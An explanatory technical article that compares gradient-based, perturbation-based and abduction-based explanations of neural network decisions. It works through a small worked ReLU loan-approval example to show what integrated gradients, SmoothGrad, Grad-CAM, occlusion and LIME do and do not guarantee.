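# Gradient-based, perturbation-based and abduction-based explanations of neural network decisions, and what each guarantees

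## What does it mean to explain one decision, and what can an explanation guarantee?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a bank's model turned down an applicant or why an image classifier labelled a photograph a beagle. Neural networks need such explanations more than most models do, because their outputs depend on a great many numerical parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. There are three main families of explanation methods. Gradient-based methods use derivatives to score each part of the input. Perturbation-based methods change the input and record how the output changes. Abduction-based methods prove that some part of the input is enough on its own to determine the decision. Their results can look much alike (a few highlighted pixels, words or table columns), but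 they support quite different conclusions.

Part of the demand for explanations is legal. The European AI Act requires that those who deploy high-risk systems be able to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) quote that clause in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and complain that researchers rarely state which conclusions an explanation method supports, or under which assumptions.

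### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features. For an image, these might be the brightness values of the pixels. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses the example of a loan model whose features are an applicant's age, income and debt-to-income ratio.

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and usually passes the result through a nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, and all three families of methods apply to a network that has already been trained.

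The last layer produces one number per class, the class score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the difference between the scores is enough, and its sign gives the decision. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where the top scores tie, which for two classes means that the difference is zero. An input can lie much closer to the boundary than it looks. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of methods for certifying networks, shows a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network reclassifies as green after one pixel is changed.

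The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where two pieces meet. The gradient at one input therefore describes the score near that input and gives no information about neighbouring pieces.

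### One decision or the whole model

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local one explains a single decision. In Haufe and colleagues' example of a network that predicts outcomes for critical-care patients, a global method gives age one importance score for all patients, and a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. Logical explanations can also be local or global. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a local sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the prediction for one input. A global sufficient reason must do so for every possible input, which is a much stronger requirement.

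A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around a single input, which is the argument for explaining decisions locally. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) makes this argument and also describes the main hazard, which is that people apply a local explanation to inputs where it no longer holds. For example, when a sentiment classifier reads "not bad" as positive, an explanation of that decision gives the word "not" a positive influence. A user who expects "not" to have the same influence in the next sentence will be wrong if that sentence contains "not good", and a list of scores doesn't show where the explanation stops applying.

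### Three families of method

Kwiatkowska and Zhang first separate methods that heuristically estimate attribution scores from methods that identify features that imply the decision. They then split the score-based group in two, giving the three families.

Gradient-based methods use the derivatives of a class score with respect to the input features, all of which can be computed in a single backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a line from a reference input to the actual one, needs a modest number of these passes. Gradient-based methods require access to the network's internals. Perturbation-based methods don't need this access because they mask or alter features, run the network again, and compare the outputs. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) points out that this takes many runs, and a lot of computation when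 every pixel needs its own run.

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the network's decision, and the hypotheses are statements of the form "feature 3 has the value 0.2". In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) translate the whole network into constraints and use an automated reasoner, which can determine whether some chosen feature values entail the decision whatever values the other features have.

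The families overlap. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, observe that a gradient is an infinitesimal perturbation. Anchors are harder to classify. An anchor is a rule, such as "the words 'not' and 'bad' are both present", under which the decision almost always stays the same. Kwiatkowska and Zhang class anchors as perturbation-based, since the algorithm finds them by sampling altered inputs, but the fit is slightly awkward because an anchor assigns no scores. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, sorts methods by their output instead and puts anchors under feature selection, apart from the scoring methods LIME and SHAP. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, likewise group anchors with techniques that look for sufficient sets of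 features, and *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) discusses them alongside probabilistic generalisations of abductive explanations.

Explanations can reasonably be sorted by the procedure that produces them or by the form of their output, but the procedure matters more for guarantees. A sampling algorithm and a theorem prover may return the same two features for the same decision, but a reader can justifiably conclude more from the theorem prover's result.

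### Three kinds of guarantee

An explanation method can guarantee that its scores satisfy an axiom, which is useful because scores are hard to test empirically. If deleting the pixels that a method scored highest lowers the class score, the method may have found the right pixels, or the network may be reacting to holes that were absent from its training images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the method from faults in the model or artefacts of the altered data. They therefore listed properties that any reasonable scores should have and proved that integrated gradients has them. One is completeness, which requires the scores a₁, ..., aₙ to add up to the difference between the network's output F at the input x and its output at a reference input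 x′, called the baseline.

a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that a result of this type is a theorem about the method. It therefore does not depend on a particular dataset or benchmark, but it does depend on the baseline, which somebody has to choose. Completeness also allows many different scores. If two features must share a difference of 1, then (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (7, −6) all satisfy it. Further axioms narrow the choice, but Haufe and colleagues regard such axioms as sanity checks that do not define a correct explanation.

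**A statistical bound.** Here the explainer chooses a sampling distribution, that is, a recipe for generating random variations of the input. The precision of a rule is the probability that a variation which satisfies the rule receives the same decision as the original. Nobody can compute this exactly for an arbitrary network, so the anchors algorithm estimates it from samples, aiming at a rule A for which

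P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee involves two probabilities. The threshold τ limits how many variations of the input may receive a different decision. At τ = 0.95, the value Ribeiro and colleagues use in their examples, up to one variation in twenty may do so. The quantity δ allows for the chance that unlucky sampling makes a poor rule look good. Both depend on the distribution from which the variations are drawn, so a rule that passes under one distribution may fail under another. Sampling alone does not provide such a bound. LIME, an earlier method by the same three researchers, fits a simple linear model to sampled variations, but they concede that one cannot tell from a LIME explanation how faithful it is.

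**A proof for every input in a region.** This guarantee requires a proof that if a set of features S keep their values from the input x, the decision stays the same for all values the remaining features can take within a stated region. The region may be the entire input space or a small ball containing only the inputs within some distance ε of x. When it is a ball, Bassan and colleagues call S a robust sufficient reason. A single counterexample in the region, however rare, would refute the claim, and the proof guarantees nothing outside the region. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) contrasts such formal guarantees with heuristic scores and associates the demand for them with safety-critical settings.

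The statistical bound and the proof are closely related, because both concern the probability that the decision stays the same given the values in S. For discrete features with a uniform distribution over them, Marques-Silva restates the logical condition as a requirement that this probability be exactly 1. Moving from an anchor to a proven set therefore means raising the threshold from, say, 0.95 to 1 and replacing an estimate with a certainty. An axiom such as completeness instead constrains how the scores relate to one another and to two outputs of the network. It does not guarantee that any set of features is enough to keep the decision the same.

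### Correct decisions and human understanding

All of these guarantees concern the relation between an explanation and a network, so they don't establish whether the network was right. For example, a proof that two features suffice for a refusal is equally valid when the refusal was a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that researchers should be able to interpret wrong predictions just as they interpret correct ones.

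An explanation can also describe a sound model accurately and still mislead people about the world. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading, and an attribution method may then give age a high score. A doctor who inferred from that score that age is a risk factor would be wrong, even though the model does use age.

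Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

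The theorem behind integrated gradients can also hold while the heatmaps do little to help the people using them. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment with two image classifiers, one of which relied on the object in the picture and the other on a text caption printed below it. Fifty people looked at heatmaps, including ones made by integrated gradients, and tried to tell which classifier relied on what. Only 52% succeeded, about what guessing would give.

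### A network small enough to check by hand

The differences between the families are easiest to see on one network that a reader can evaluate with pencil and paper. It has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1, and a single score:

g(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 − 25·ReLU(x₃ − 0.96)

The decision is "approve" when g is positive and "refuse" otherwise. For example, x₁ and x₂ might measure a loan applicant's income and savings, and x₃ their existing debt.

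The formula contains a minimum, which is not a ReLU, but a short identity removes it. For any s of at least 0, min(1, s) = s − ReLU(s − 1): if s is at most 1 the ReLU is zero and s remains, and if s is larger the subtraction leaves s − (s − 1) = 1. Because x₁ + x₂ is never negative, it also equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂). So g is an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer of three units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
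- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − 0.96)

and its output is g = h₁ − h₂ − 25h₃ − 0.5.

We want to explain the network's decision on the input (1, 1, 0). For this input, h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0, so g = 2 − 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the network approves.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
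| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | refuse |

Either of the first two features at full value raises the score to 0.5, and adding the other then has no effect because the sum is capped at 1. Researchers call this saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a two-input network whose output likewise stays constant once its inputs sum to more than 1.

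The third feature, x₃, can veto an approval, but only near the top of its range. It has no effect on the score from 0 to 0.96. Above 0.96, the score falls by 0.25 for every additional 0.01, and from 0.98 upwards the network refuses whatever the values of x₁ and x₂, because together they contribute at most 1. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₃ is drawn uniformly at random from its range, the approval stands with probability 0.98, but setting x₃ to 1 always overturns it.

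## What do gradient-based scores measure, and what do their axioms ensure?

The simplest gradient-based method scores each feature by the partial derivative of the class score F at the input x. For a small change δ to the input,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + δ₁·∂F/∂x₁ + ... + δₙ·∂F/∂xₙ

with an error that shrinks faster than δ does. A feature's score is therefore the effect of an infinitesimal change to that feature, per unit of change. In a linear model the approximation is exact at any distance and the derivatives are simply the model's coefficients. Saliency maps, as Nielsen and colleagues describe them, carry the idea over to deep networks by taking the absolute value of each derivative.

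On the example network at (1, 1, 0), raising x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ at the same rate, and the output subtracts one from the other, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0. The same is true of x₂. The unit h₃ is inactive, so the derivative for x₃ is also 0, and the gradient is (0, 0, 0). This is correct, because the score is saturated here and small changes to the inputs don't affect it, but it doesn't help explain why the network approved.

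Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this saturation problem with the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, yet the derivative at 2 is zero. To rule out such cases, their sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, but this doesn't help when the derivative is zero.

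### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the flat spot by collecting derivatives all the way from the baseline x′ to the input. Take the straight line γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. Along it the output depends on α alone, so the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) F(γ(α)) dα

By the chain rule, the derivative inside the integral is a sum with one term per feature, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂F/∂xᵢ evaluated at γ(α). Integrating term by term splits the whole difference into n parts, and each part is the score of one feature:

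IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα

This also proves completeness. The integral equals F(x) − F(x′), and the scores are the parts it was split into, so they sum to that difference.

With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline in the example, the line to (1, 1, 0) consists of the points (α, α, 0), where g = min(1, 2α) − 0.5. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5, and the same holds for x₂. The third feature is 0 at both ends, so the factor x₃ − x′₃ makes its score zero. The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0) sum to 1, which is g(1, 1, 0) − g(0, 0, 0) = 0.5 − (−0.5).

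A ReLU network has kinks where no derivative exists, so the proof needs more care than Sundararajan and colleagues gave it. They assumed a function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this assumption is too weak, because Cantor's staircase function satisfies it and rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Their corrected version requires the function to be Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input (ReLU networks satisfy this), and differentiable at almost every point of the line itself. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails the second condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), since every point of that line is a kink. The example network satisfies both conditions, because its line meets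 kinks at only two points, touching one at the start and crossing one at α = 0.5.

Completeness lets an analyst treat attribution scores as shares of a network's prediction score. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. The attributions also helped them find a fault in a related network. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to an architecture that did not fully combine atom features with pair features.

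### The remaining axioms

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output on every input get the same scores. Derivatives depend only on the function, so the plain gradient and integrated gradients both satisfy it. DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed, escapes saturation by passing finite differences from the baseline back through the layers, and it pays for this by depending on the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that shows it:

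- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two formulas give the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both, while DeepLIFT's standard rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other. Integrated gradients can also give different scores for equivalent formulas when the function has kinks. Deep-learning software usually sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients then score max(x₁, x₂) as (0, 1) when it is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and as (1, 0) when it is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

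Three more axioms complete the usual list. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function doesn't depend on. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry preservation requires equal scores for two features if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, as is the case for x₁ and x₂ here.

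### Whether the axioms single out one method

Any reasonable path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight line, yields scores that satisfy completeness. In the example, raising x₁ before x₂ gives (1, 0, 0), and the opposite order gives (0, 1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness together, and that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry. Both claims are false as stated.

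The claim about path methods comes from economics, where a theorem describes fair ways to split the cost of a shared project. In that setting, costs never fall when somebody demands more, and nobody's share is negative, but a network's class score can fall as a feature rises. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that without the economists' restrictions, methods whose paths double back also satisfy all four axioms, and can give a feature a negative score even when raising a feature never lowers the output. They added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, that forbids negative scores in that case. With it, the permitted methods are the averages over paths that never double back, and there are still infinitely many of them.

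The symmetry claim fails for a simpler reason, because symmetry preservation doesn't constrain how a method treats two features whose values differ from each other in the input or in the baseline. A method may therefore follow a straight line where the axiom applies and a curve everywhere else. Lerma and Lucas constructed such a method, but acknowledged that it was artificial and saw no reason to prefer it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a less artificial method that adapts the path to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry.

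Adding axioms can restore uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves, for example, that integrated gradients are the only method based on a single path without reversals that preserves symmetry and gives the same scores when a feature's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another result uses proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each score is proportional to the feature's value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this sounds more natural for dividing the returns on an investment than for explaining a network, and they doubt that a single best method exists.

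Their doubt seems right. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the entire output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the features to their input values, gives 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. So the uniqueness theorems show which assumption a user accepts by choosing integrated gradients, but they don't show that the scores are correct.

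### The choice of baseline

The axioms do not determine the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the network's output is near zero, so that the user can read the scores as a division of the output itself. They also recommend that it convey a complete absence of signal, as a black image does, or a zero vector in place of each word. They want both because a tiny, deliberately chosen alteration to a picture of a microscope can produce an image with zero output for "elephant", and scores measured against that image would partly reflect the alteration.

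The example network shows how much the scores depend on this choice. The four rows below all explain the same approval of (1, 1, 0) and satisfy completeness.

| Baseline | g at the baseline | Integrated gradients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −1.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0) | 0 | (0.25, 0.25, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0.98) | 0 | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

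Depending on the baseline, debt gets none, half or all of the credit for the approval. The last two baselines both score exactly zero, so the near-zero rule can't be used to choose between them. It also isn't obvious what an absence of signal would be for an applicant, since having zero debt counts in their favor but having zero income doesn't.

A similar problem arises with images. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the input scores zero whatever the network does with it, which Lundstrom and colleagues note is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird. Practitioners have tried averaging over a black and a white baseline, blurred or noisy images, and random training images. With a random baseline X′, a form of completeness still holds, because the scores sum to F(x) minus the average of F(X′). The analyst then has to choose a distribution instead of a single point.

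### Replacing the integral by a sum

Implementations approximate the integral for a large network, usually by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, which takes m backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They also recommend checking whether the computed scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), and raising m if they don't.

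The check matters when a network changes abruptly. For the baseline (0, 0, 1), the exact scores are (0.5, 0.5, 1), and the third feature affects the output only along the first 4% of the line. With 20 steps, the first sample lies at α = 0.05, past this stretch, so the program returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). These scores sum to 1 instead of 2, so the check catches the error. With 300 steps, the third score is about 0.92 and the total is about 4% short. A correct total doesn't guarantee correct scores, because errors in two features can cancel.

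### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the input N times, computing a map E for each noisy copy, and averaging:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) · Σ E(x + noiseⱼ)

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the usual noise level for SmoothGrad as a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. When E is the plain gradient, SmoothGrad gives the average slope of the score in a neighbourhood of the input, which agrees in expectation with a variant of LIME. This average depends only on the function the network computes, so SmoothGrad keeps implementation invariance. Averaging also preserves linearity and the dummy axiom.

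Averaged gradients do not satisfy completeness, because without a baseline there is no output difference for the scores to sum to. *SmoothGrad* (2017) also averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input x. Those scores sum to the average output over the copies minus the output at the baseline, so they no longer account exactly for the decision at x.

Averaging also doesn't reliably fix saturation. At (1, 1, 0), with noise of standard deviation 0.15, roughly one noisy copy in a million falls below x₁ + x₂ = 1, and even fewer have x₃ above 0.96, so a run with any ordinary number of copies would return (0, 0, 0) again. Seven in eight copies would also lie outside the permitted range, because each feature sits at an end of its interval and has a one-in-two chance of being pushed out by noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a source of residual noise in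 SmoothGrad's maps and puts their contribution as high as 12.62%.

Grad-CAM works inside the network. A convolutional image classifier slides small filters over the picture, and its last convolutional layer yields a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, called feature maps, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over all the cells of each map to get a weight wₖ, and then computes

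Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ·Aᵏ)

The final ReLU discards regions that count against the class, and the program enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports that such maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

Grad-CAM keeps very little of the axiomatic guarantee. It has no baseline, so it cannot satisfy completeness. Sensitivity fails because a saturated score gives zero weights, and the final ReLU breaks linearity. Implementation invariance also fails, because two networks can compute the same function through different last layers. Once the map is enlarged, a highlighted patch can cover a pixel that has no influence. Grad-CAM does not apply to the example network, which has no convolutional layer.

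### Tests on randomised networks

Researchers mostly judged these maps by eye when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, testing whether a map changes when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones in stages, starting at the output layer and working down until all the weights were random, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier, and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In another test they shuffled the training labels and trained the smaller networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains a learned relation between image and label ought to change.

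Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. It and its product with Grad-CAM barely changed when the weights were randomised, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation between absolute scores stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible after several stages of randomisation.

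The outline survives because integrated gradients multiply an averaged derivative by x − x′, which is the image itself when the baseline is black. For a linear model w·x, the score of feature i is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·wᵢ, so random weights yield a noisy copy of the input. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print half this value, an error that a completeness check would have caught.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these checks depends on the images. Its tests used images containing several objects, with networks trained to respond to only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so these tests give no reason to prefer either method. The 2018 result may therefore be partly due to using images dominated by one object,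 in which trained and untrained networks have the same edges to respond to.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's scores depend on the network's weights. A method that scrambled the weights into meaningless scores would pass perfectly, and the plain gradient passes even though it returns (0, 0, 0) for the example. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises its own network layer by layer, finds low similarity between the maps before and after, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which the test can't establish.

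*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared attribution maps with human annotations of the diseased area in two sets of chest X-rays and the animal in one set of pet photographs. It covered 11 image models and five methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. In most comparisons, larger models' maps matched the annotations no better than smaller models' maps, and sometimes worse. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve the match. Some models predicted well even though almost none of the attribution fell in the annotated area.

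This last finding may mean that the maps are poor, or that they correctly show that the model relies on something outside the diseased area, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same problem with scoring maps against boxes drawn around objects, since an object's surroundings can legitimately contribute to a prediction.

### Small changes to the input

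In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and searched for changes to the image that were too small to see and preserved the predicted class, but changed the explanation as much as possible. Their main experiment tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. No pixel could change by more than a set amount, at most 8 in the runs described here. An algorithm changed the image in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the scores of the top pixels or most displaced the map's centre of mass.

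Randomly raising or lowering every pixel's value by 8 left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods, although the broad shape of the maps did not change much. The deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. One moved the highlighted region from a trailer truck to a cloud above it without changing the network's classification of "trailer truck". Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to attack.

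High dimension explains part of the effect. If the score is a curved function of a weighted sum w·x, changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. That total grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in slope. A purely linear model is unaffected because its gradient is the same everywhere.

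Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the changed maps to the network rather than to the gradient method. A gradient map measures sensitivity at one point, and it was correct both before and after the attack because the network's slope had changed. The example network's gradient also changes sharply near x₃ = 0.96, from (0, 0, 0) at (1, 1, 0.95) to (0, 0, −25) at (1, 1, 0.97), although the network approves both inputs. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0, 0) change only from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, −0.25), because averaging along the line reduces the effect of the jump.

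Averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, does not always keep the scores stable under small changes to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues prove a bound on how fast the scores can change when the network's gradient varies smoothly, and show that the bound can fail for networks with ReLUs or maxima. For example, for the function max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), the scores are (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1).

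### Accounts and predictions

For a given function, baseline and path, the axioms ensure that the scores add up to the difference between the function's output at the input and its output at the baseline. They also ensure that features the function ignores get a score of zero, and that interchangeable features with the same input and baseline values get equal scores. These properties are proved mathematically, so experiments on images can't refute them.

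The scores don't justify predictions about changed inputs. In the example, a score of 0.5 for x₁ suggests that removing it would lower the output by 0.5, but setting x₁ alone to 0 changes nothing, because x₂ still holds the sum at its cap. The output falls by 1, the total that completeness requires the scores to sum to, only when both features are reset. The third feature scores zero, yet raising it to 1 reverses the decision. Integrated gradients use only derivatives along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), where x₃ stays at 0. Deleting the veto from the network would leave the scores at (0.5, 0.5, 0), so an applicant cannot learn from them whether taking on debt could lead to the loan being refused. Impossibility theorems show that the problem extends well beyond this network.

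## What do LIME and SHAP estimate, and how reliable is the estimate?

The simplest perturbation-based method is occlusion, which removes one part of the input at a time. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) defines a part's score as the output on the full input minus the output without that part. The paper studies networks that take graphs as input, where one can delete an edge. Most other networks need a value for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value, for instance with a baseline.

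On the example network at (1, 1, 0), occlusion with the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives the scores (0, 0, 0), because resetting x₁ or x₂ alone does not change the output and x₃ already equals its baseline. If the baseline for x₃ were 1, its score would be 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

Occlusion misses x₁ and x₂ because each makes up for the loss of the other. A method has to remove features in combination to detect this, and n features have 2ⁿ combinations. LIME and SHAP both test many combinations and reduce the results to one number per feature, but they weight the combinations differently.

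### How LIME works

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the network near one input by a linear model and presents the coefficients of that model as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for texts and images:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and represent it as a list of ones. A zero in the list means that the part is absent, with the word deleted or the patch greyed out.
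2. Switch off random selections of parts to get N altered inputs z, and run the network on each to get the output f(z).
3. Give each altered input the weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x and σ is the kernel width. Inputs far from x, relative to σ, then count for little.
4. Select at most K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and fit a linear model to the selected parts by weighted least squares.

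Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which belonged to the atheism class.

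Ribeiro et al. also name two limits of LIME. First, the chosen parts of the input may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, no selection of patches can explain a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it faithfully. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the sampled outputs, and they suggest showing users this measurement.

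### What the kernel width does

The example network is small enough to fit without sampling. Take (0, 0, 0) as the replacement values. The third feature is 0 whether it is present or absent, so its coefficient is 0. Keeping or removing x₁ and x₂ gives four combinations. The network's output is −0.5 when both are absent and 0.5 otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common before weighting, the least-squares coefficient of x₁, and equally of x₂, is

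1 / (1 + exp(1/σ²))

| Kernel width σ | Coefficient of x₁ and of x₂ | Linear model's output at (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The network's true output is 0.5. With a narrow kernel, the linear model is accurate at the input but attributes almost nothing to either feature, much as the gradient does. With a wide kernel, it shows that the features matter, but its prediction for the input being explained is off by half. Each row of the table is the best linear fit for its own weighting, and more samples would not help to choose between them.

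In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived what LIME converges to on tables of numbers. Tabular LIME divides each feature's range into bins (four by default) that hold equal shares of the training data. A feature counts as present when its altered value falls into the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model and normally distributed samples, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n for n samples. Features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from noise.

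However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and can be zero. In one experiment, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features had no effect. At a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the model depends equally strongly on both. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ fell to zero, and taking more samples would only have brought the estimate closer to that wrong value.

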